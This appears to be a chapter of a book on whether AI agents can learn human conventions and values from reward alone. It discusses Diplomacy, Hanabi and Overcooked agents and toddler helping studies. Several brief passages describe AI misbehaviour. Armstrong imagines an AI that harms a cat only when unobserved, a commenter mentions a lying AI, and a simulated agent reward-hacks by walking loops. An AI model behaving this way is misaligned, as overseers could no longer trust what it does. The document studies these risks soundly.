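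Enforcement can weaken in a similar way. Partway through training, Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped their agents from updating their predictions of what the group would punish. When they let the updates continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the agents may have forgotten how to punish an offence once it became rare, which allowed it to return. They could not rule out that the agents had instead learned to punish cooperators by mistake.

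A more direct test would be to train agents under sanctions, then remove the punishers, leave learning switched on and count the violations. If the agents had internalised the rule, they would keep complying even after breaking it a few times without being punished.

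## Diplomacy learned without human games

Agents that learn only from each other develop their own codes and norms, which outsiders may not share. The board game Diplomacy has provided the most direct large-scale test of how much this matters when the outsiders are people. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without showing it any human moves, then placed it among programs that had learned from human games.

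### Orders that carry messages

In Diplomacy, seven players each lead a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them with supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. The game uses no dice. Each turn, the players write an order for each of their armies and fleets, then reveal them all at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit.

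A unit can't usually take a defended province without support. Suppose England has an army in Belgium, and France and Germany have armies next door, in Burgundy and the Ruhr. If the French army moves to Belgium and the German army supports that move, they attack with a strength of two against one and succeed. If both armies move to Belgium, or each supports a move that the other doesn't make, England keeps the province.

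Diplomacy players usually negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, explain that a player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or declare war by placing units in threatening positions. In human games without messages, 14.7 per cent of support orders went to another player's unit, but only 7.7 per cent of those made the difference between success and failure. Where players could talk privately, they supported each other about as often, but 23.6 per cent of that support was decisive.

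If nobody wins outright, the players share one point in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

### How DORA learns

A player may have as many as 17 units, with an average of 26 possible orders for each, and often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations in a single turn. DORA narrows these down with two neural networks. One proposes promising sets of orders, and the other is a value function that estimates each player's final score from a given position. DORA plays all seven sides in training, and each turn has five steps:

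1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates combinations of these orders, and the value network estimates how good the resulting positions are for each player.
3. The program calculates an approximate equilibrium for the turn by regret matching. It plays the turn repeatedly in simulation and favours the orders that would have done better than its past choices. If one set of orders would have earned 3 points more in total and another 1 point more, it chooses the first 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent.
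4. Each player's orders come from this equilibrium, with an occasional random choice for exploration.
5. Training adjusts the proposal network towards the equilibrium, and the value network towards the average value of the positions that follow.

The value update is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γ Σ σ(a)V(s′)]

Here s is the current position, a is a combination of all players' orders, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, and s′ is the position it leads to. The reward r is zero until the game ends, and α sets the size of the correction. With α at one half and γ at 1, an estimated score of 0.20 for France rises to 0.25 if the following positions average 0.30. The tea robot corrected its estimates in the same way, but here the next situation depends on seven players.

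DORA can't learn from orders that the proposal network never suggests. In one game against a person, an earlier version moved a French army next to Austria's supply centres. Only two of Austria's more than four million possible sets of orders would dislodge the army. DORA overlooked both, but its human opponents soon found how to dislodge it.

DORA discovers such orders by taking a good set of orders, picking a place on the map and giving new random orders to the units around it. In training it tries about 1,000 variations at a time. If the best one clearly improves the player's expected score, DORA adds it to the candidates and recalculates the equilibrium. The final version had learned Austria's reply. Bakhtin and colleagues supplied the rules, an exact simulator and this search procedure, but no human games and no rewards for intermediate successes.

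### Results with two players and with seven

DORA first played a two-player version, France against Austria, on the full map. Its opponents were five leading players on a Diplomacy website, including the top-ranked one. In 26 games DORA averaged 87 per cent of the points, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, which is considered much harder to play.

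For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA from scratch. They played one copy of it against six copies of another program, then one copy of that program against six copies of DORA. The other programs included Paquette and colleagues' DipNet, which imitates human moves, and SearchBot, which also learned from human games but looks one turn ahead for an equilibrium.

| The single player | The other six | Single player's score |
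|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| A second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots. It did better among the weaker DipNets, but SearchBot scored 49.4 per cent against the same opposition. Six copies of DORA left SearchBot with almost nothing, which they could not have done if DORA were simply a bad player. The last two rows are the best evidence that DORA's conventions were the problem. The same method produced both versions of DORA from different random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

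Three expert players found other weaknesses in DORA in 2022, when Bakhtin and colleagues had them review games by DORA and other agents without telling them which was which. One complained of blunders that had nothing to do with cooperation, and said DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another noticed that DORA didn't allow for vindictiveness and that, when playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it had never faced an opponent in training who would sacrifice points to get even, unless those copies had learned to do so.

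DORA learned from reward alone in the strictest sense. The proposal lets the learner live among people, so DORA's failure doesn't refute it. But DORA needed 600,000 training updates, each on about a thousand positions, and people could hardly play enough games with it to supply them. An agent that learned this slowly could not learn human conventions from live players.

### Why two players are different from seven

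In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose such a game has two equilibria, (a, b) and (a′, b′). Let u be the first player's expected score, which the first player tries to raise and the second tries to lower. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

The first and third steps hold because the first player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the other two hold because the second player can't. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the scores in it are equal. Two players who have learned different equilibria can therefore play each other without either losing anything. If the opponent makes mistakes, a player who sticks to an equilibrium does at least as well.

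DORA only approximates an equilibrium, so this guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit the two-player version, and the opponent won 90.5 per cent of its games. The top human players found no such weakness in the games they played.

Seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum overall, but two players can both gain at a third's expense. For example, France and Germany can attack Belgium together, with one moving in and the other supporting. Either choice of who moves is an equilibrium for the two of them. But if they have learned different arrangements, either both armies move and the attack fails, or both offer support and neither moves. Diplomacy has many choices like this, and, like the cook who changes households in the signalling game, an agent can't tell from its success with its usual partners which convention others use.

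### Why a human starting point is not enough

An obvious remedy is to imitate human games first and then improve by self-play, as Paquette and colleagues did with DipNet. After self-play, 9.1 per cent of its support orders went to other players' units, up from 7.4, but the share of this support that was decisive fell from 10.2 to 5.3 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of their 2021 agent that started from human games. In one variant, they kept using the original human-trained network to propose orders during training, to keep self-play closer to human play. A single copy of this variant scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, compared with 11.0 for DORA. Its score fell to 34.3 per cent after 100,000 updates and 28.4 after 300,000. When training could also change the proposals, the score was 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 after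 300,000.

The agents drifted because imitation set only their starting point. After that, their reward depended on how well they did against copies of themselves. If all the copies gradually switch from "France moves" to "Germany moves", they earn as much as before, so nothing in the reward brings them back. The meanings of words drift in the same way when a speaker and a listener both keep learning.

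### Staying close to human play

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues kept the human games in view throughout training. They first trained a network on about 46,000 online games to imitate human moves, and called its policy τ, the anchor. Each player i then maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the player's expected reward, given its own policy πᵢ and the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]. It is zero when the agent plays exactly like the imitated humans, and rises as the agent chooses orders that people rarely choose. A higher weight λ keeps the agent closer to human play and leaves it less free to pursue reward.

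When the calculation has settled, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, but B would earn 0.05 more on average. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so about 94 per cent of the time. If the two orders earn the same, Q has no effect and the agent chooses them in the human proportions, whatever the value of λ above zero. The human games therefore settle the choice between conventions when reward can't.

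In training, Bakhtin and colleagues drew each player's λ at random, so the simulated players ranged from close imitators of people to more independent ones. In a game, the finished agent, Diplodocus, uses a very low λ for itself but models the other players as possibly closer to human play. Of its two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

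In a mixed population of programs, the two versions scored 28 and 29 per cent. An agent that also started from human games but had no anchor scored 15 per cent, and a retrained DORA scored 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from continuing to anchor the agent to human play during training. As training continued, Diplodocus-High remained good at predicting human moves, while the agents without an anchor became worse at it.

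The main test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was present but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. One, BRBot, had trained to do as well as possible against a fixed model that imitated human players.

| Player | Average score | Rank by rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 50 |
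| Best-ranked person | 25% | 2 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 50 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games. The results show that Diplodocus could compete with strong human players and that DORA was much weaker. With standard errors of about four percentage points, they do not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

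All three experts named one of the Diplodocus agents as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which. One said that Diplodocus-High seemed "very much in it for itself", and that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, so its helpful moves sometimes achieved nothing. This is expected from the formula. The agent predicts people and follows their conventions, but its reward is still its own score, and the formula gives no weight to how an ally does.

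Later work needs fewer human games. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to play no-press Diplomacy. The model beat Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy program from Meta, with 1.5 per cent of the data Cicero required. But a language model has already learned from a lot of human text, so it doesn't necessarily start with less human help.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

Other researchers have tried to make agents compatible with people without any human data. One of their test games is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other limited hints about the cards' colours or numbers and try to build five coloured stacks, for a maximum of 25 points.

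Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pair, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other.

Their solution is easiest to see in a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose the same one of the nine, so they get 1 when they play each other. But a stranger has only a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so their average reward with strangers is about 0.11. The tenth lever is a better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

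Other-play finds this answer by randomly relabelling the game for each partner during training:

maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the pair's expected reward, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a code in which red alone means "discard" stops working. Other-play raised the average score of separately trained agents playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable, the score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

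Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Even so, 45 per cent of its games with people ended in failure, compared with 85 per cent for the self-play agent.

The test was small, but the improvement was large. The method assumes that the designer can list the game's symmetries. It helps agents avoid arbitrary conventions, but it does not teach them the ones people use. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, other-play would do no better than chance. Two people might both choose the first lever, just as two friends who lose each other in New York may think of the same meeting place. They can do this because they share a background, which the relabelling removes.

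Human Hanabi players have also developed elaborate conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player games from a website where players follow a shared set of conventions. They trained human-like test partners by imitation and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, much as in Diplodocus. After testing existing methods with and without human data, they concluded that these methods still have great difficulty working with human-like partners. By comparison, the best self-play agents average 24.61 points with their own partners.

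### Many partners in one kitchen

Methods without human data have done best in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simple version as a test for AI. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with each other but much worse with a model of a human player.

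Strouse, McKee and colleagues solved much of this problem in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, halfway and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these saved versions, which stayed fixed. The separately trained partners had different habits, such as passing on the left or the right, and the early versions stood in for unskilled cooks.

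In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred that agent to all the others. In tests with a model of a human player, removing the partially trained partners from the agent's training cut deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

The new agent even outperformed one that had trained with an imitation of human players. But Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded human games per kitchen, and they used half of that data for a separate test model. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than relying on a little human data, but not that human data is unnecessary.

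Overcooked also suits the method because the kitchen layout leaves only a few sensible ways to cooperate and each cook can see what the other is doing. If a person steps left, an agent trained with partners who step either way can step right. A pool of 32 partners is much less likely to include the conventions of human Diplomacy players, and Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might require an unrealistically large pool.

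Later studies have improved on these results. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that searches for different conventions, and people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study with 119 people found that an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy led to higher team scores than two earlier methods. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training an agent with varied partners is often not enough for it to cooperate reliably with new ones. They block parts of the game during training to create a wider range of situations, and report good results with people.

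Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, as the novices of Ndousse and colleagues did. In a study with 73 people, it outscored five earlier kinds of agent in two kitchens where it had never trained, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. In a simpler foraging game, agents that trained by self-play in varied surroundings still formed private conventions. With new partners in new places, they scored only about half as much as the new agent.

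All these methods assume that the agent and the person are working for the same known reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where they aren't. In one kitchen, onion soup is the quickest way to earn points, so all the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably spend the extra time on tomato soup, but the agent spoils that plan. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences to the pool, even when those preferences earn fewer points. Someone then has to decide which preferences to include, because the game's reward gives the agent no reason to make tomato soup.

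## How children learn values, and what they start with

The Diplomacy agent DORA trained on hundreds of millions of positions and still did badly among players who had learned from people. A child, by contrast, picks up the language, manners and many of the values of whichever family it grows up in within a few years. Children are an attractive model for AI because they seem to learn by living among people who sometimes praise or scold them. But the comparison supports the reward-alone proposal only if reward accounts for most of this learning and children don't start with something that an AI lacks.

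### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that played the game well, and suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily.

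Turing proposed teaching a "child machine" partly through rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. He experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a real success.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey very little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can learn no more than their number allows. Turing's example is a child who must discover the poem "Casabianca" through a game of twenty questions in which every "no" is a blow. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has seven words. Suppose the child knows 1,024 words, all equally likely. Each answer can at best halve the number of words that remain, so each word takes ten answers and the line takes 70. About half the answers will be "no", so the child receives about 35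 blows to learn a line that the teacher could have read aloud in a few seconds.

Turing concluded that reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching process, and that the machine also needed "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. His child machine was therefore never meant to learn strictly from reward alone. His argument doesn't rule out a looser version of the proposal, in which the agent also watches people, because watching is another channel. But it implies that the agent must learn most of what it learns about people by watching them, and learn from reward which parts are useful.

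LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that one agent needs language to share another's values robustly. He compares the problem to taking a car to a mechanic, who knows which repairs it needs and can exploit the owner's ignorance. LaCroix argues that when the values are complex, only language can convey enough information to prevent such problems. Language is probably not necessary for recognising simple goals, since very young children do this before they can say much. It is harder to see how anybody could learn the difference between a white lie and a fraud without language.

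### Trying things out or copying people

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether children start by imitating others. Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees infants waving their hands, moving their eyes and making sounds to find out what happens. An infant may want to make the sound its mother makes, but nobody shows it the muscle movements that produce it. Sutton said psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation.

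Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Someone in the Arctic who wants to eat seal has to make bait, find and kill the seal, and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work out all these steps alone, so young people have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. In a later essay, *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel argued that the way people acquire language, laws and technology is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch, but also differs from how a language model is trained.

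Sutton may be right about how an infant learns, and Patel may be right about the source of what it learns. The DeepMind agent in the sphere games had no record of its companion's actions, yet it learned to copy the companion because copying brought reward. A child could learn to imitate in a similar way and then learn what its elders know by imitating them.

Sutton also told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if that is true of intelligence, it is less helpful for understanding human values. Squirrels have no rules about queueing or keeping promises, so these rules belong to the remaining part, which Sutton considers small.

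Sutton does not think that infants learn only from reward either. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information, Sutton answered, much as he and Silver had in 2021, that an agent learns from everything it senses. He said that reward for an animal means gaining pleasure and avoiding pain, perhaps with an extra reward for understanding its environment better. He did not say whether infants find another person's smile pleasant from birth or only because food tends to follow it.

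### The machinery behind an upbringing

Critics of the comparison between raising a child and training an AI think that upbringing works only because of the machinery already inside the child, and that the same upbringing would not work on a different kind of system. People easily overlook this machinery because it is much the same in nearly every child, while differences in upbringing are easy to see.

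An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic equipment than one that always has thick fur, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind only when kind parents raise it needs more built into it than a mind that is kind whatever happens. Children also don't simply copy what they encounter. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without a full grammar develop a language that has one.

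On this view, a programmer who can't write a program that is always kind certainly can't write one that becomes kind in response to kind parents. This goes too far if it means somebody must write that response by hand, since trained networks acquire many responses that no programmer wrote. But something in the training must still favour kindness over other responses to the same parents, such as learning how to get things from them.

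Scott Viteri, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that upbringing matters. He thinks only a small range of minds work well, so capable minds tend to become alike. Image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. He expects values to become alike too, because large projects require cooperation. He thinks that by the time octopuses could build computers and train language models, they would have reasonably human values. But he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so he thinks researchers should learn to be good parents to it.

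The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the discussion below the essay that a rock raised by a loving family just sits there. When Viteri replied that he was talking about AI, Byrnes described a robot that lives in the same home as a child but searches the house for a chess set and then spends ten years playing chess against itself. Most children learn to get on with other children because they want to play with them, and Byrnes attributes this desire to a play drive in the brain. If the programmers give an AI a similar drive, its upbringing no longer fully explains what it becomes. Viteri agreed that programmers must supply something, but he thinks they can do it with little intervention, by arranging how the AI interacts with its surroundings.

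It is also hard to tell whether an upbringing has worked. Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote the proof about irrational agents with Mindermann, raised this problem in *The challenges of bringing up AIs* at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. Suppose a family teaches a household AI not to hurt the cat, and the AI stops pulling its tail. The AI may have become friendly to cats, or it may have learned to pull tails only when nobody is looking. It may behave well until it leaves the home where it was trained, or it may believe that the rule protects only tabbies. Parents rely on a theory of children's minds that comes from evolution, culture and their own experience, and Armstrong sees no reason to expect that theory to fit an AI.

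Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called OpenCog, answered that his confidence came from its design, not from a resemblance to children. OpenCog stores its goals explicitly, so its developers could check what a young system was pursuing and watch for changes as it matured. A commenter pointed out that this might expose a lying AI but would help much less with the other two failures. An AI's good performance today doesn't show how it will act in very different circumstances, and people can't easily compare its categories with their own. Goertzel's answer is also harder to apply to a neural network, whose goals, if it has any, aren't written in a form people can read.

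### Toddlers who help without a reward

If children need a built-in interest in other people, it should show itself early and without payment. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 children aged 18 months with an unfamiliar man who kept running into difficulties. There were ten tasks, each with a control version in which much the same thing happened but the man didn't need help. Four of the tasks were:

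| The man needs help | The control version |
|---|---|
| He drops a marker and can't reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| He wants to put magazines in a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top |
| A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book beside the stack |
| He drops a spoon through a hole in a box and doesn't know about a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

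Each child did five tasks in the first version and five in the control version, so for every task Warneken and Tomasello compared 12 children with 12 others. In six of the ten tasks, including all four in the table, the children did the helpful action significantly more often when the man needed it. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, and they took 5.2 seconds on average to do so. The man never thanked or rewarded them, and 84 per cent of their helping came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned his problem.

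The control versions rule out that the children just liked picking things up or tidying. The children had to distinguish a marker the man wanted from one he had thrown away, so they grasped what he was trying to do, and they acted on it without being asked. This is good evidence for one of the four achievements, grasping aims, and some evidence for another, caring.

Children may already have learned to help by 18 months, because people smile at helpful babies. Warneken and Tomasello reply that children this young have had little verbal encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks and the man they helped were new to them. That makes a purely learned habit less likely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

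Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also helped, but reliably only when their caretaker was reaching for an object, perhaps because the goals in the other kinds of task were harder to recognise. They handed over the object 5, 10 and 9 times out of a possible 13 when she needed it, and 0, 3 and 0 times out of 13 when she didn't. People had rewarded them before for handing over things they already held, but not for fetching things that were out of reach. In a later study, *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. The inclination to help may therefore be older than our species.

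A second experiment directly tested how rewards affect helping. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello had 36 children each help a woman five times by handing her things she had dropped. She gave a third of the children a toy cube each time, which they could use to make a machine jingle. She thanked and praised another third, and simply carried on with her work in front of the rest. All the children then had nine more chances to help, without cubes or praise, but they usually had to leave an attractive musical toy to do it.

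| What the children had received before | How often they helped afterwards |
|---|---|
| A cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Nothing | 89% |

The cubes made children less helpful, while praise made no significant difference. Warneken and Tomasello's explanation is that children who receive cubes start to treat helping as a way to get something. A simpler learner might also help less if it came to expect a cube and gave up when none arrived. But a learner that cared only about the woman's rewards would have no reason to leave its toy after helping five times without a reward, yet the children who had received nothing helped most.

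Each group had only 12 children, all of them already inclined to help. Another 18 had dropped out because they stayed with their parent, never helped or helped too seldom. Later results for somewhat older children are broadly consistent. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, studied 96 three-year-olds and found that those who had earlier received material rewards for sharing equally were less willing to give things up to make a division fair. Zapata (2024) repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of those who had received rewards stopped helping. This is a weak contradiction at most, because only two of the 36 toddlers in the original experiment had stopped completely.

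*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarizes related work in which toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and children just over two help people who haven't noticed that they need it. Preschoolers and adults, by contrast, are sensitive to an audience. Concern for reputation therefore seems to come later than the inclination to help. If children first helped for approval and only later came to care, one would expect the opposite order.

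### Infants' preferences and psychopathy

Other evidence for an early moral sense has held up less well. In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and colleagues had infants watch a wooden character try to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and most of the infants later reached for the helper. Many researchers took this as a sign that babies judge others before they can talk. But when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment in the ManyBabies 4 project, 49 per cent of the infants chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. The preference may be much weaker than the first study suggested, appear later, or not exist. The toddler experiments don't depend on this preference, since they measured what children did themselves.

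Most children who grow up in ordinary homes come to care about others to some extent, but the few who are psychopathic seem not to. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a small change to the human brain is enough to make a normal upbringing fail, so nobody should expect the same upbringing to work on an AI, which differs from a child far more. Byrnes mentions psychopathic children as an exception to the rule that children want to get on with their peers.

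Researchers dispute whether psychopathic people understand right and wrong and lack only the motivation to act on that understanding. If so, a person can learn what others value without coming to share those values. This still wouldn't show that the ability to care is innate, because harsh treatment in childhood could also affect it.

### How long parenting lasts

Researchers try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. In the simplest model, a is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes and c is the share that comes from growing up in the same home. The correlations between twins are then

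identical: a + c

fraternal: a/2 + c

Suppose identical twins' scores for generosity correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Fraternal twins share, on average, half as much of their genetic variation as identical twins, so the difference of 0.2 represents half the genetic effect. Doubling it attributes 40% of the variation in scores to genes, which leaves 10% for the environment the twins share. The remaining half comes from experiences they don't share, chance and measurement error. These estimates rest on several assumptions, including that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones.

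In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes writes that genes predict a good deal of adult personality, and that how parents raised a child makes little difference to it unless they were abusive or neglectful. He adds that parenting can affect how young children behave, but the effect fades as they grow up. Byrnes gives no figures and relies on popular accounts by Judith Harris and Bryan Caplan.

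Byrnes thinks such findings are what one should expect if people learn their goals by reinforcement and the reward comes from inside the child, though many people take them as evidence against this kind of learning. A child learns what feels rewarding around its parents, then among friends, and later as an adult. Because the innate reward function keeps working throughout life and varies genetically between people, grown-up children drift towards what suits them. Some early lessons persist, such as regional accents and certain phobias, but Byrnes regards them as exceptions.

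Parents also have much less control over a child's rewards than a programmer has over an agent's. In Byrnes's illustration, a child who enjoys being defiant may get that pleasure 3,000 times a day, at the moment of each defiant thought. Praise comes a few times a day, may come just after the child has gotten away with something bad, and may not even please the child. Programmers don't have this problem, notes a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue about what advanced AI would want. They can write the reward function however they like, but they have to know what to write.

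Genes can also work through experience. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that a person who is small and weak for genetic reasons has more to fear from aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious as a result. A twin study would count this as a genetic effect even though the anxiety was learned.

The twin method has a more important limit for values, because it measures only what makes people differ. If every family in a country teaches its children to queue, parenting explains none of the differences in queueing there, even though all the children have learned it. The findings suggest that ordinary differences in parenting style have little effect on an adult's character, but not that a child who grew up in another country would have the same values.

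### A simulated learner and its caregiver

People keep some of the values their parents taught them even when their parents are no longer there to reward them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated one possible explanation in *Value Internalization*.

Their learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random places. It has 20 steps in each episode, and every move forward costs it 0.045. A caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches the green square. The learner maximises

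U = Rₑ + Rₛ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here only the cost of moving, and Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver. If the green square is four moves away, the trip is worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, ignoring the slight discount for delay. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and the same trip is worth −0.18. A standard reinforcement learning agent had learned to go to the green square, but it soon stopped. The agent was right to stop, given its reward. It had complied with the caregiver's wishes for as long as that paid, like the agent at the apple tree after the guard retired.

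A second agent also had a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. When the caregiver left, the network's prediction, Rᵢ, took over:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. After its caregiver left, the agent kept going to the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. It had internalised the goal by the usual test, which is whether a learner keeps pursuing a taught goal when nobody is there to reward it.

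The agent with the internal reward could also keep learning without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. After practising there for another 6,000 episodes, the agent with the internal reward did significantly better than an agent that had stopped learning. Its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards. This can work partly because the internal model only has to classify a single action as good or not, while the policy has to find the whole route.

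The result depends on how well the agent has learned the caregiver's reward. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops. Its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.25 for entering one empty square. The agent loses 0.18 by walking a loop of four squares to enter it again, so it gains 0.07 with every lap. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this reward hacking. In this case, the agent exploits its own mistaken idea of what the caregiver wanted.

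More teaching makes such mistakes rarer. In the simulation, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use this to suggest when a young learner should become independent. If B(n) is the benefit of having received n pieces of feedback and C(n) is the cost of giving them, the learner is ready when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

that is, when another lesson would cost more than it was worth.

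In the last experiment, a boulder blocks another player's path to a green square, and only the learner can move it. The caregiver rewards the learner when the other player reaches the square. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. The plain agent then stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model kept moving boulders in grids it had never seen.

This is closer to caring than anything the berry-eating agents did, since the agent makes a sacrifice for another player's success with nobody left to reward or punish it. But the other player always wants to reach the green square, so the agent never has to find out what that player wants. The toddlers passed a harder test by leaving the marker where it was when the man had thrown it away. In an equivalent test, the other player would stop wanting to reach the square. An agent that had learned only to value the sight of a player on a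 green square would presumably keep clearing the path.

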